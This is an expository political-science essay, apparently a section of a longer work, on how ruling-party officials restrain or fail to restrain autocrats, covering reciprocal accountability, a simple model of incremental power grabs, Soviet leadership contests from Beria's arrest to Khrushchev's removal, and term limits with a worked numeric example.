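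The second episode is the better evidence because Stalin's illness wasn't part of anyone's plan to change how the leadership worked. But the group met as a bureau of the Council of Ministers, a government body with routine business to get through, and Stalin could have stopped the meetings. The orderly meetings show that his colleagues could work as a committee, but they don't show that his colleagues could have overruled him.

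Boix and Svolik's broader tests use legislatures, which are easier to count across countries than working politburos. They find that legislatures are more common in dictatorships where their measures of the balance of power predict they would be. They also find that leaders who govern with institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) reports that empirical support for the idea that legislatures stabilize autocracies is still limited, partly because the data do not measure power-sharing directly.

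### Reciprocal accountability

In communist parties, most of the people who could remove a leader depend on that leader for their careers. Under this arrangement, called *reciprocal accountability*, the leader appoints officials who can confirm or remove the leader. *Red Sunset* (Roeder 1993) uses the term for the Soviet Union between 1953 and 1986, and *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (Shirk 1993) applies it to China.

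The Soviet leadership in Moscow could promote regional secretaries or end their careers. But the general secretary also needed a majority on the Central Committee, where regional secretaries held seats, and they would notice how Moscow treated their colleagues. The general secretary could fairly safely dismiss one of them for incompetence, but dismissing ten in a year to make room for friends might persuade the rest that they were next.

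The relationship also affects policy, because politicians who want the top job compete for officials' support. Shirk argues that Chinese leaders in the 1980s won over provincial officials partly by letting provinces keep more of their revenue. Roeder emphasizes that Soviet leaders could not easily reform the bureaucracy they depended on, and he traces the system's stagnation to these rules. Officials with enough power to restrain a tyrant can also block reforms, and they may be more interested in doing that.

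Reciprocal accountability can weaken over time because the leader gradually chooses the voters. Suppose a new general secretary inherits 200 posts that carry Central Committee seats and fills 25 of them a year. After four years, half the holders owe their jobs to the new leader, and the next congress can seat them. Officials are therefore most independent early in a leader's term, when most of them still owe their posts to somebody else. But promotion does not guarantee loyalty, and Khrushchev had promoted some of the people who voted him out in 1964.

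Some writers doubt that the officials choose anyone. ChinaFile's *The Red Emperor* says that China's top leaders are "chosen from—though not by" the Politburo, and that the same is true of each larger body down to the party congress. The New York Review of Books, describing the work of Cheng Li, a specialist on Chinese leaders, also says that the Central Committee approves the top appointments automatically.

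These descriptions are probably accurate for ordinary years, but they do not show whether the committee has influence. If a leader proposes only people the committee will accept, the committee will approve every proposal, even though it has influenced all of them. A powerless committee would produce the same voting record. The difference should become visible when the top leaders disagree and one side needs the committee, as happened in Moscow in 1957. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk, 2018) describes a return to personal rule, so Shirk does not treat reciprocal accountability as permanent.

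The number of officials with a say also matters. *A Model of Chinese Central Government*, by Mario Gilli and Yuan Li, considers a leader who may or may not want what the country needs but must keep the support of the selectorate, the officials with the power to remove a leader. It concludes that a selectorate of intermediate size restrains such a leader best. In a later version, *Accountability in One-Party Government* (2014), Gilli and Li add citizens who can revolt, and find that the threat of revolt and the threat of removal by officials are both crucial to what the leader does. Officials may therefore be less effective on their own than accounts of party politics suggest.

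### How small steps succeed where a large one fails

A ruler can defeat officials who would win an open fight, as this simplified example shows. The example does not come from any of the works above.

Suppose a power grab would leave officials with a fraction *r* of their present position, and resistance would succeed with probability *p*. Officials who resist keep everything if they win and nothing if they lose, so resisting leaves them with a fraction *p* of their position on average. Giving in leaves them with *r*, so they resist when *p* is greater than *r*.

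The chance of success, *p*, depends on *k* and *q*. *k* (unrelated to κ) is the share of state institutions, such as ministries, provincial offices, police departments and newspapers, run by officials who would join. *q* is the chance that the ruler does not discover the plan first. In the example, *p* = *k* × *q*.

If *k* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, then *p* is 0.72. Officials resist if the ruler tries to take two-fifths of their position, which would leave them 0.6. They let it pass if the ruler takes a tenth, because a 72 percent chance of keeping everything is worth less than keeping 90 percent for certain. But suppose the ruler uses each small gain to put loyal people in charge of some offices, which cuts *k* by a tenth.

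| Small grabs tolerated so far | *k* | *p* | Response to a grab that leaves 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.72 | Resist |
| One | 0.72 | 0.65 | Resist |
| Two | 0.65 | 0.58 | Give in |

After two small grabs, the large one succeeds. The officials end up with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49 percent, of what they had at the start. If the ruler had tried to take the other 51 percent all at once, they would have fought, and probably won.

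The result depends on the officials judging each step separately. If they had known where the first step would lead, they would have compared 0.72 with 0.49 and resisted immediately. Real officials can think ahead, but they cannot be sure that one dismissal will lead to more, and the ruler can usually give a reason for it, such as corruption. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026), introducing a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, argue that researchers should study personalization as this kind of gradual process instead of sorting regimes into fixed types.

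Written rules can help officials by making some steps impossible to hide. A leader can replace one police chief without attracting much notice, but cannot serve a third term in secret.

How fast *k* falls also matters. If the officials lost only 2 percent of the machinery with each step they tolerated, the ruler would need ten steps before the large grab succeeded, so the officials would have more time to notice. Anything that lets the state's work go on without these officials lowers *k*, including loyal replacements, a parallel office or, in principle, AI.

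The example also treats *k* and *q* as independent, though a larger plot is harder to hide. If each participant has a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away, a group of ten stays secret about 90 percent of the time and a group of fifty only about 61 percent. Officials need enough people to control the machinery but few enough to keep the plan secret. A scheduled Central Committee meeting makes this easier, because a hundred members can arrive in the capital on the same day without raising suspicion.

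### Why each official would rather wait

The example treats the officials as one person making one decision. In practice, each official decides separately, and the first to speak takes the greatest risk. An official who stays out keeps her post if the others succeed and is safer if they fail. Joining helps her only if her support would decide the outcome, which becomes less likely as the number of powerful colleagues grows. This collective action problem can protect a ruler whom the officials could easily remove together. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) starts from the same puzzle of why some ruling coalitions that could push back against a leader do not.

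By this reasoning, five powerful officials could be a better check on a ruler than fifty. If only one person can stop the ruler, that person cannot leave the job to someone else. Adding people with independent power makes the group more capable but gives each member less reason to act.

In autocracies since 1946, insiders' attempts to replace the leader but keep the regime fit this account reasonably well. Army officers and party officials each made fewer attempts where the other group was stronger. Tanks and armored vehicles provide a further test, because they make a coup slower and more destructive for the army to carry out. If party officials usually wait for the army, they should act more often when the army is less able to. Party officials did act about 12 percent more often for a one-standard-deviation increase in the army's mechanization.

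These patterns are suggestive, but they have other possible explanations. Officers under a strong party may be more content, although the statistical model is meant to account for this. Officials may also hold back because they fear that a rival group will side with the ruler, which reflects distrust more than waiting for others to act. The mechanization result is harder to explain by distrust, but does not rule it out. Coups are also only the most visible form of resistance, and the data would miss officials who delay orders or withhold information.

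Whether officials join a rebellion depends heavily on what happens to those who stay out. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally who stays loyal gets nothing if the rebellion succeeds, so staying out is also a gamble. Officials who think the ruler is about to lose will then hurry to join the rebels. If bystanders keep their jobs whoever wins, they have much less reason to join. A challenger who promises to forgive everyone may make the ruler's supporters less desperate, but also gives undecided officials a reason to stay out.

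Officials also have to worry about one another after they win. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) explains a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do, and nobody can make a binding promise not to do it again. If four politicians have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the first three have 12 together and can remove the fourth. None of them would rather join the fourth against the others, because he could later eliminate any one or two partners. Acemoglu and colleagues liken the fourth politician to Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues removed him after Stalin's death in 1953.

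If the model includes a fifth politician with power of 20, whom Gehlbach and colleagues compare to Stalin, nobody acts. The other four have 22 between them, just enough to remove him if all four joined. But the one with 10, Beria, would refuse because the remaining three would eliminate him next. His fear of his colleagues therefore helps protect Stalin, even though no one in the model likes or trusts the ruler. This result depends on the assumption that promises are worthless. Party rules on appointments and removals could make promises more credible if officials expected one another to follow those rules.

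### When force decides

Most dictators who lose power are not voted out. Regime insiders carried out most of the unconstitutional removals that Svolik counted, many of them by military coup. Gehlbach and colleagues cite figures from Svolik's book on all changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. Given these figures, a Central Committee's right to elect the leader might look like a formality.

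The same figures also show that these changes involved different degrees of force. If two-thirds broke the rules and one-third were violent, at least a third broke the rules without open violence. At least a sixth broke them without the military. The totals cover every kind of dictatorship, including military regimes, where officers are the ruling group. Successful military coups have been rare under communist parties, so the overall shares are a poor guide to how communist leaders lose power.

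More fundamentally, the count cannot include threats that worked. Suppose a president wants to stay for a second term, learns that the party's senior figures and generals would remove him, and retires on time. The records will show a regular handover without force, just as they would if he had wanted to retire. The share of leaders removed by force is therefore a poor measure of how often the threat of force kept others within the rules.

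Armed officers may even make a bargain more reliable. Geddes (2009), in *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals*, argues that commanders of a professional military can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officer corps and credibly threaten to oust one who does not. The dictator's best choice is then to accept consultative institutions. In that case force and rules support each other, though the officers are protecting their own share of power and may not care about the party's.

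The objection does show that party officials cannot rely on votes alone. The colleagues who removed Beria needed army officers to arrest him, and Khrushchev's opponents in 1964 had the head of the security police on their side. Guinea's politicians had no such support when Sékou Touré died, and the army pushed them aside within days. What a Central Committee can do therefore depends directly on who controls the security apparatus and promotes officers, which the second half of the personalism questionnaire covers. A leader who personally chooses the bodyguards and the commander of the capital's garrison could lose a vote in the committee and have its members arrested before they left the building.

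## Collective leadership in the Soviet Union after Stalin

When Stalin died in March 1953, the colleagues who took over his government distrusted one another, and one of them, Beria, was taking charge of the police. They promised *collective leadership*, with the top posts divided among several people and major decisions made in committee. Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) recounts that when Chinese officials asked a visiting Soviet delegation in 1954 who their country's top leader was, the delegation answered "collective leadership". By 1958 Khrushchev had pushed most of these colleagues out of power, and in 1964 a new group of colleagues removed him.

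Historians know more about these struggles than about most others within ruling parties, because many of the records became public in the 1990s. The Politburo was called the Presidium during all of these struggles.

| Date | Outcome | Body that decided | Army and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1953 | Stalin's heirs divide his posts | Joint session of party and government bodies | Beria takes the police, Nikolai Bulganin the defense ministry |
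| June 1953 | Beria's colleagues arrest him | Presidium, with the Central Committee told afterward | Army officers make the arrest and shut out Beria's police |
| June 1957 | Khrushchev survives a Presidium majority against him | Central Committee | The defense minister and the police chief both back Khrushchev |
| October 1964 | Khrushchev loses office | Presidium, then Central Committee | The police chief joins the plot and the army stays out |

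### Rules or force

Roeder explains Soviet politics by the system's basic rules, which he calls the Bolshevik "constitution". After 1953, these rules made the leader and the Central Committee accountable to each other. On this account, a leader should have stayed in power only as long as he looked after officials' careers and did not threaten too many of them.

Torigian thinks the rules were much too weak for that. He tests two sets of predictions against archival documents and memoirs. If the rules worked, a known group of people would choose whoever offered officials the best jobs or policies, and the army and police would simply carry out the decision. If the rules were weak, personal standing and damaging information would matter more than policy, rivals would fight over which body got to decide, and commanders would choose whose orders to obey. He finds the second pattern in each contest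 and calls it a "knife fight with weird rules". He argues the same about Deng Xiaoping's rise in China and, more briefly, Stalin's victory over Leon Trotsky in the 1920s.

Torigian, however, counts rules as institutions only if they are clear and an impartial third party enforces them. Boix and Svolik argue that no such third party exists in a dictatorship, so every dictatorship would fail this test. A more useful question is whether the party's rules ever affected who won, or what the winner could do afterward. Torigian accepts that they had some effect. Rivals tried not to break the rules more than they needed to, losers did not leave the party to fight it from outside, and soldiers did not act against a united civilian leadership.

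### Dividing Stalin's posts

In October 1952 Stalin replaced the Politburo with a larger Presidium of 25 members and, in a speech to the Central Committee, attacked two of his oldest associates, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan. Historians generally believe that he meant to get rid of the older leaders. On March 5, 1953, as he lay dying, senior party and government figures met and restored a small Presidium with the old leaders on it. Collective leadership therefore began with a breach of the party rules, which required a congress to approve such a change, but the new arrangement suited almost everybody at the top.

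Georgy Malenkov became premier. Beria, Molotov, Bulganin and Lazar Kaganovich became his first deputies, and most of them ran a major ministry as well. Malenkov also belonged to the Secretariat, which managed the party's staff and appointments, but he gave up that position on March 14. This left Khrushchev as the senior party secretary.

The bargain seemed reasonable for Malenkov because he was premier, a post that Lenin and Stalin had both held and that people regarded as the country's most important job. Khrushchev did not receive the title of first secretary, which had replaced general secretary, until September 1953. But his party post gave him influence over officials' careers. Between March 1953 and February 1956, according to Torigian, he replaced 45 of the 84 first secretaries who ran republics and regions directly under the Central Committee. He also gave regional committees more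 control over budgets and personnel.

This is strong evidence for Roeder's side of the argument. Malenkov had the more prestigious post, but Khrushchev's let him choose many of the people who might later decide between them. In the spring of 1953, though, neither post offered much protection against Beria.

### The arrest of Beria

Beria's ministry had its own troops, could listen to the other leaders' conversations and supplied their guards. Its archives recorded what those leaders had done under Stalin. His colleagues had much less reason to object to his policies. He banned torture, reopened some of Stalin's most notorious cases and proposed letting people live where they liked. The documents that Torigian cites put his position on East Germany close to Molotov's, although an older account holds that he fell because he wanted to give up on socialism there.

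Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Beria could have ordered the guards to seize the conspirators as soon as they raised his dismissal. They therefore turned to the army. On June 26 the Presidium met in the Kremlin while a group of officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko, waited in a nearby room. On a signal from Malenkov, the officers came in and took Beria away.

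The commander of the Moscow military district supported Beria, so Zhukov had suggested holding an exercise outside the capital that the commander would have to attend. Tank divisions moved into Moscow, and around midnight thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards around the building where Beria was. Beria spent the following weeks in an underground bunker, out of reach of his own forces.

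No official transcript of the meeting has turned up, and the participants' accounts conflict. In the draft of his speech, Malenkov proposed only to dismiss Beria as deputy premier and put him in charge of the oil industry. Khrushchev wrote that there was no formal vote. Zhukov told an acquaintance that some of those present seemed to suspect a military coup. The accounts agree, however, that army officers seized Beria, a member of the Presidium, during the meeting.

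Under the party rules, removing a member of the Central Committee required a two-thirds vote of that committee, and any member could demand to be present when the party judged his conduct. The leaders arrested Beria without such a vote or hearing. When the Central Committee met in July, he was still in the bunker, and one speaker admitted learning of the arrest only the day before. The leaders had replaced the chief prosecutor immediately after the arrest, and they later set up a special court of eight judges, only two of whom had a connection with the justice system. One of the judges was Moskalenko, who had helped arrest Beria. The court sentenced Beria to death in December.

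This episode supports Torigian's argument almost completely. Malenkov said in 1957 that without Moskalenko the conspirators would have been "without power or means". Party rules gave Beria no protection, and his colleagues' votes would have been useless without the officers. Even so, the officers acted at the request of senior civilians, and another marshal had refused to take part.

Beria's arrest also made later disputes less dangerous. In 1954 the leaders moved the security police into a new body, the KGB, and put it under closer party control. No later Soviet leadership contest ended in an execution. By removing Beria, his colleagues restrained a possible dictator, since he alone among them controlled a force that could arrest the others. It is less clear whether he meant to become a dictator, since Torigian finds no reliable evidence that he was planning a coup.

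### The Presidium against Khrushchev

Khrushchev then moved against his remaining rivals one at a time. Malenkov was a conciliatory chairman who avoided building a cult around himself, and peasants liked him for cutting farm taxes. Khrushchev had him removed as premier in 1955, with Molotov's help. Molotov lost the foreign ministry in 1956, although five of his colleagues wanted him to keep it at least a little longer. He later regretted joining the attack on Malenkov and said Khrushchev had tricked him.

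By June 1957 seven of the Presidium's eleven full members wanted to stop Khrushchev, including Bulganin, now premier, and Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state. They disagreed about much of policy, and several insisted that they had no quarrel with the party's general line, but they all feared Khrushchev's growing dominance. He rushed decisions through, and in May he had told a gathering of intellectuals, many of them outside the party, about his disagreements with Molotov. Among other things, the group wanted Presidium members to take turns as chair.

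Seven members of the Presidium confronted Khrushchev at a meeting on June 18 and had the votes to remove him. Khrushchev and Mikoyan stalled. Zhukov, by then defense minister, told the meeting that the army would not support removals from the leadership, and military planes began bringing Central Committee members to Moscow. A group of members already in the city demanded entry to the meeting, and when the Presidium refused, KGB chief Ivan Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev led them in anyway. Maksim Saburov, one of the seven, said that officers had come today and tanks would come tomorrow.

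Nobody took minutes between June 18 and June 21, and several people later claimed to have rescued Khrushchev. Mikoyan wrote that he had done it, and Zhukov recalled Khrushchev telling him that only Zhukov could have. Brown (2025), in *‘She Saved Him’*, argues that the credit belongs above all to Ekaterina Furtseva, a Central Committee secretary and the only woman in the leadership. A 1962 CIA analysis said she was generally believed to have contacted members in Moscow and summoned others from the provinces. Some of the early reports about her were rumors, but somebody had to get word to Zhukov, who was on army duty 65 kilometers away when the meeting began, and most histories do not explain who did.

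The Central Committee met from June 22 to June 29. Zhukov read out documents showing that Molotov and Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. Kaganovich asked whether Khrushchev had also signed such papers in Ukraine. It was a fair question, but Khrushchev's side controlled the archives, and a former security officer later said that Serov had destroyed the papers that would have incriminated Khrushchev.

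The committee backed Khrushchev and expelled his main opponents, whom he labeled the "Anti-Party Group," from the leadership. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group*, Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia and Malenkov went to run a hydroelectric station in Kazakhstan. Bulganin remained premier until 1958, because punishing everyone at once would have revealed how many leaders had opposed Khrushchev.

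Western observers drew opposite conclusions that autumn. Charles Bohlen, until recently the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the outcome proved that collective leadership was real. Commentary's *Khrushchev's Russia* concluded that Khrushchev had just ended the "fiction" of it.

Bohlen had a point, because no Central Committee had overruled a majority of the Presidium before. Many of its members were regional secretaries who had gained from Khrushchev's policies, and Molotov said that Khrushchev had put together his own Central Committee. Roeder's account would predict this.

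It is harder to say how the committee would have voted without pressure. Khrushchev was moving the management of industry from Moscow to the regions, and many ministers on the committee did not want to leave. One of his supporters acknowledged that Molotov had reason to hope for their votes. The introduction to the Wilson Center's English translation of the transcripts describes the outcome as uncertain before the meeting opened but clear by the third day, when the army, the security organs and the committee were all on Khrushchev's side. Torigian thinks Khrushchev's opponents had lost before the meeting began.

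The best evidence for Torigian's view is in Mikoyan's memoirs. Mikoyan believed that the Central Committee would certainly have approved Khrushchev's dismissal if the Presidium had presented it as already decided. If he was right, the same members who backed Khrushchev would have voted against him, and the struggle was over whether they would learn of the dispute before the Presidium had settled it. Zhukov and Serov made sure they did by getting them to Moscow and into the meeting.

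The rules still mattered, despite the role of the soldiers and police. During the crisis Zhukov offered to arrest Khrushchev's opponents. Mikhail Suslov, another Khrushchev supporter, asked what crime they could be accused of, and Khrushchev chose to rely on the Central Committee. Only the Central Committee could overrule the Presidium with some claim to legality, which is why its members were flown in to vote.

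Khrushchev turned on Zhukov and dismissed him within four months. In 1958 he became premier while remaining party leader. Molotov later wrote that nobody could find the slightest opposition to Khrushchev in thousands of pages of published party proceedings from 1957 to October 1964. The Central Committee had shown that it could decide who led the party, but it did not use that ability to make Khrushchev share power.

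### Turnover quotas and divided committees

The party congress of October 1961 adopted rules that made turnover compulsory, although the regional officials who had supported Khrushchev might have expected safer careers in return. At each regular election, new people had to fill at least a quarter of the seats on the Central Committee and its Presidium. The quota was a third for republic and regional committees and half for city and district ones. A regional committee of 90 therefore had to replace at least 30 members each time, however well they had done their jobs.

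The rules also limited most committee members to three terms in a row. Leaders of recognized authority could stay longer if they won three-quarters of the vote in a secret ballot, so the limit was unlikely to force Khrushchev out.

These term rules restricted the officials who were supposed to restrain the leader much more than they restricted the leader. An official who has to leave after a few years has less time to gather followers, as in Meng's example of the defense minister. Regular turnover can also bring in abler people and break up corrupt local networks. Khrushchev had reason to want it, since farming and industry were in serious difficulty and he seems to have doubted that the party's officials were good enough to fix them.

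In November 1962 Khrushchev went further and split most regional party committees in two, one for industry and one for agriculture. In a province with steelworks in its main city and wheat farms around it, for example, the first secretary had been responsible for both and was the most powerful person in the province. After the split, that secretary might keep the steelworks while a second party leader of equal rank took over the farms. Neither could speak for the whole province, and each could blame the other when things went wrong.

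The split reduced the share of the state that any one official could bring to a plot against the ruler, but it also gave many officials the same grievance at the same time. Many of those who had just lost control of half a province sat on the Central Committee.

### The removal of Khrushchev

By 1964 nearly every major group in the Soviet elite had a serious complaint against Khrushchev, according to *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev*. He reorganized the administration repeatedly and bullied subordinates in public. Party officials formed the largest part of the coalition against him, and they were especially angry about his term limits and turnover quotas.

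The members of the Presidium were also afraid for themselves. Mikoyan thought that Khrushchev had provoked them by promising to bring younger people into the Presidium after his vacation. Petro Shelest, the party leader in Ukraine, suggested that the leaders simply meet and talk. Leonid Brezhnev, a senior party secretary and one of the main plotters, almost screamed at him that whoever spoke first would be the first to go. Brezhnev wept and said, "He will shoot all of us", when he heard that Khrushchev might have found out about the plot.

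So the plotters prepared in secret. Because the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, was one of them, Khrushchev could not count on the police to warn him or arrest his opponents. The army backed neither side. When Khrushchev came back from vacation on October 13, the Presidium confronted him. One speech went on so long that Alexei Kosygin, a deputy premier, interrupted to warn that the Central Committee's members might come and carry them all out, as in 1957.

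The plotters had taken care to avoid that. *Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly*, an American newspaper report, said that most of the Central Committee's roughly 170 members were already in Moscow. Khrushchev fought back furiously in the Presidium. The next day he sat silently through the Central Committee meeting that accepted his departure, according to the historian Roy Medvedev, excerpted in *Khrushchev in retirement* (2020).

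Torigian does not regard Khrushchev's removal as a victory for collective leadership. Khrushchev's colleagues had put up with years of humiliation, acted only when they thought they were about to lose their jobs, and gave him no chance to change his ways. Torigian also thinks Khrushchev could have saved himself by reshuffling the leadership first.

All of this is well supported, but it fits the institutional account better than Torigian allows. Reciprocal accountability predicts that officials will act when a leader threatens too many of their posts, whether or not they care about open debate, and that is roughly what happened. The secrecy shows how dangerous the attempt was, and the KGB's part in it shows that a majority alone might not have been enough. Still, the conspirators had needed tanks in 1953, and Khrushchev had needed military planes in 1957. In 1964 two meetings were enough once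 the KGB had changed sides, and Khrushchev was allowed to retire to a country house.

### Brezhnev's secure posts

*To Oust Khrushchev, Brezhnev Promised End to Rapid Cadres Turnover* (Goble, 2022) summarizes a book by Emil Pain, a Moscow specialist on ethnic politics, who writes that Brezhnev won over the leaders of the Soviet republics by promising to replace officials less often. A later book is weak evidence for a private promise, but Brezhnev behaved as if he had made one.

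In November 1964, a month after Khrushchev fell, the Central Committee voted to reunite the divided regional committees. This was the new leaders' first major policy change. They also brought back the central industrial ministries and dissolved the regional economic councils that Khrushchev had created in 1957 (Gorlizki and Khlevniuk, *Substate Dictatorship*, 2020). The next party congress, in 1966, dropped the turnover quotas. Officials called the new approach "trust in cadres" (party personnel).

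Gorlizki (2017), in *Too Much Trust*, studied how Moscow governed the regions of Kabardino-Balkaria, Kirov and Krasnodar under Brezhnev. He argues that Brezhnev turned to lasting personal relationships because Khrushchev's experiments with institutions had failed. Governing through regional leaders Moscow knew well took less effort than constantly checking and replacing them. These leaders faced modest but stable limits, and a seniority system let officials predict when they would be promoted.

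This is good evidence that rules and customs mattered below the top. Torigian's book is likely to miss such evidence because he studies moments when the leaders were already fighting, and not, for example, a regional secretary who kept his job for fifteen years because Moscow respected an understanding. Brezhnev had a strong reason to keep that understanding. *The Soviet Regional Leadership* (2017) reports that by 1976 secretaries of republic and regional committees held 36 percent of the full seats on the Central Committee, more than any other group.

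Collective leadership had a weaker record at the top of the Soviet system. In October 1964 the Central Committee decided that one person should no longer be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became party leader and Kosygin became premier. Two days after Khrushchev's removal, an American official told President Lyndon Johnson that the arrangement would probably be temporary, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964).

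The rule that the party leader could not also be premier turned out to be one of the most durable limits in Soviet politics. Brezhnev never became premier, and neither did any party leader after him. But the rule was much less successful at dividing power. A declassified CIA study found that two other party secretaries, Nikolai Podgorny and Alexander Shelepin, at first seemed to have more real power than Brezhnev. By December 1965, Brezhnev had gained the upper hand and moved Podgorny out of the Secretariat. Over the following years he removed or weakened many of the people who had helped him to power, including Podgorny, Shelepin, Shelest and Kosygin.

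Brezhnev came to dominate the Politburo gradually, and without threatening the mass of officials below it. He could do so because he left the regions alone, a bargain Khrushchev had broken. The threat of the leader's removal protected officials' jobs from him, but it did little to preserve an equal say for his colleagues.

When Brezhnev's health failed, his power did not return to the full Politburo. According to Torigian, if KGB chief Yuri Andropov, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and foreign minister Andrei Gromyko agreed on something and Brezhnev supported it, nobody else dared to object. When Mikhail Gorbachev complained that Brezhnev was falling asleep at a meeting, Andropov replied that the stability of the party, the country and even the world required them to support Brezhnev.

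Secure posts also harmed the country. Pain argues that long tenure let the leaders of the republics build their own power bases, which prepared the way for the breakup of the Soviet Union. Roeder blames the system's stagnation on officials' hold over their leaders. Both write with hindsight, and many other things had also gone wrong by the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

The effect on the leaders' ages is easier to see. It was partly due to Stalin's purges, which had opened high posts to very young people who then grew old together. Ustinov, for instance, had become armaments minister at 32. But Brezhnev's policy kept them in place. He died in office in November 1982, aged 75. Andropov succeeded him at 68 and died fifteen months later, and Konstantin Chernenko took over at 72 and died after thirteen months. The quotas of 1961 would have forced the party to replace at least a quarter of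 the Politburo at every congress, but its members had given them up to protect their own careers. No other party rule obliged a sick general secretary to retire.

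## Term limits and succession rules

People often use "term limit" for several rules that restrict a leader in different ways. A *term rule* is any written or customary limit on how long, or to what age, a person may hold a post. The Soviet ban on being both party leader and premier was not a term rule, because it did not limit how long anyone could hold either post. The table gives three kinds of term rule and two related rules, one on combining posts and one on who succeeds a leader.

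| Rule | Example | What a leader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on terms in one office | A president may serve two five-year terms | Move to another powerful office |
| Limit on total years | Nobody may spend more than ten years in top posts | Rule through somebody else |
| Retirement age | Nobody over 70 may start a new term | Stay for decades after starting young |
| Ban on holding two posts | The party leader may not also be premier | Keep one post for life |
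| Named order of succession | The vice president takes over if the president dies | Stay for life and keep changing the vice president |

The wording of a limit can matter as much as its type. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) note in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that Turkey replaced a single seven-year presidential term with a limit of two five-year terms. This raised the maximum by only three years. A retirement age affects people at different times, so a leader of 60 who introduces a limit of 70 can use it immediately against a rival of 71 and will not be subject to it for ten years.

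Some term limits forbid only consecutive terms, while others bar a former president for life. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a ban on consecutive terms because they can hope to return. They add that other political forces can grow stronger while the president is out of office. This seems right only if the president really gives up power on leaving.

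### Which office the limit covers

Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term in 2008, so Dmitry Medvedev became president and Putin became prime minister. Putin continued to run the country and returned to the presidency in 2012.

A limit on the presidency is even easier to get around where the leader's power comes from a party post. China, for example, limited its state president to two terms from 1982 to 2018 but set no such limit for the party's general secretary.

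In Tanzania the president always chairs the ruling party as well, according to *Presidential Term Limits and Regime Types* (Osei, Akinocho and Mwombela, 2020), so a president who reaches the two-term limit gives up both posts. If retiring presidents could keep the party chair, the limit would restrain them much less.

Togo's rulers have tried several ways to get around presidential term limits. Gnassingbé Eyadéma's government abolished the limit in 2002. In 2019, under his son Faure Gnassingbé, parliament restored the limit but did not count the terms Faure had already served, so he could run twice more. In 2025 he moved to a new and more powerful post, president of the council of ministers, which has no term limit.

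Leaders cannot always keep their power after leaving office, however. Versteeg and colleagues found six presidents since 2000 who tried to keep control through a chosen successor, and four of them failed. Once in office, the successor can give orders to ministers and the police and has little reason to keep obeying a predecessor.

### A fixed date and the people waiting

A fixed end date for a leader's term gives officials an obvious moment to act together, and they know the date years in advance. They may disagree about whether a leader has consulted them enough, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether a term has ended.

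Leaders seem to take the end date of their terms seriously. Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to evade presidential term limits between 2000 and 2018, and none involved a president simply ignoring the constitution. They cite nine earlier cases of leaders who did, from Costa Rica in 1870 to Eritrea in 1993. Modern presidents who want to stay usually try to change the rule before their terms end.

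An attempt to change term limits is also hard to hide, and opponents can organize against it. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature over proposed amendments. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before its introduction in parliament because he realized it might fail.

Popular resistance caused most of the failures in this study. The cases therefore support the idea that a clear breach helps people act together, but they provide less evidence about whether party officials would do so.

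Officials have a more personal reason to want the leader to leave on time. When a president retires, a minister may become president, a governor may take the minister's place, and a deputy may become governor. If the president stays for life, all of them may remain in their current jobs for decades.

But a new leader may also dismiss people whom the old one promoted, so officials who owe their posts to the leader may have more to lose than gain from a succession. In Rwanda, prominent members of Paul Kagame's own party called for him to stay beyond the end of his term in 2017. About 3.6 million people, out of some six million voters, signed petitions to allow this, and 98.9 percent of voters approved the change in a referendum.

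### Why officials might believe the promise

Waiting makes sense only if loyal officials can expect a reward. Magaloni's *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* models an official who can either build a conspiracy or work within the regime. An official who does not conspire poses no threat, so the ruler has no reason to offer anything. Ambitious people who foresee this are more likely to conspire. Paying off a strong conspirator does not solve the problem, since someone who can seize the whole government has little reason to settle for a payment.

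Her solution is a party that controls promotion and offers loyal officials a career in which each post is worth more than the last. The ruler can still purge individuals, but frequent purges make that promise less believable and give officials more reason to conspire.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *n* be the chance that the party keeps its promise, *o* the value of the first post, π the rate at which posts grow in value, and δ the value today of a dollar next year. If rewards begin next year, loyalty is worth:

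*n* × δ*o* / (1 − δ(1 + π))

Suppose δ is 0.9, *o* is 2 and π is 5 percent. A certain career is worth 32.7. The presidency is worth 10 a year, or 100 in today's terms if the holder can keep it forever. An official has a 30 percent chance of seizing it, and the attempt reduces the official's payoff by 10. Conspiracy is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20.

If the presidency lasts only six years, it is worth 46.9 and conspiracy is worth just 4.1.

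| Chance that the party keeps its promise | Value of loyalty | Value of conspiracy, no term limit | Value of conspiracy, six-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.2 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 19.6 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 20 | 4.1 |

Without a term limit, the official stays loyal only if the party is at least 61 percent likely to keep its promise; with one, the threshold falls to 13 percent. The limit reduces the gain from seizing the presidency, which is close to Magaloni's explanation of how Mexico's ruling party began. But the calculation assumes that a usurper would also have to obey the limit. A general who could seize power and then abolish the limit would still stand to gain the full 100.

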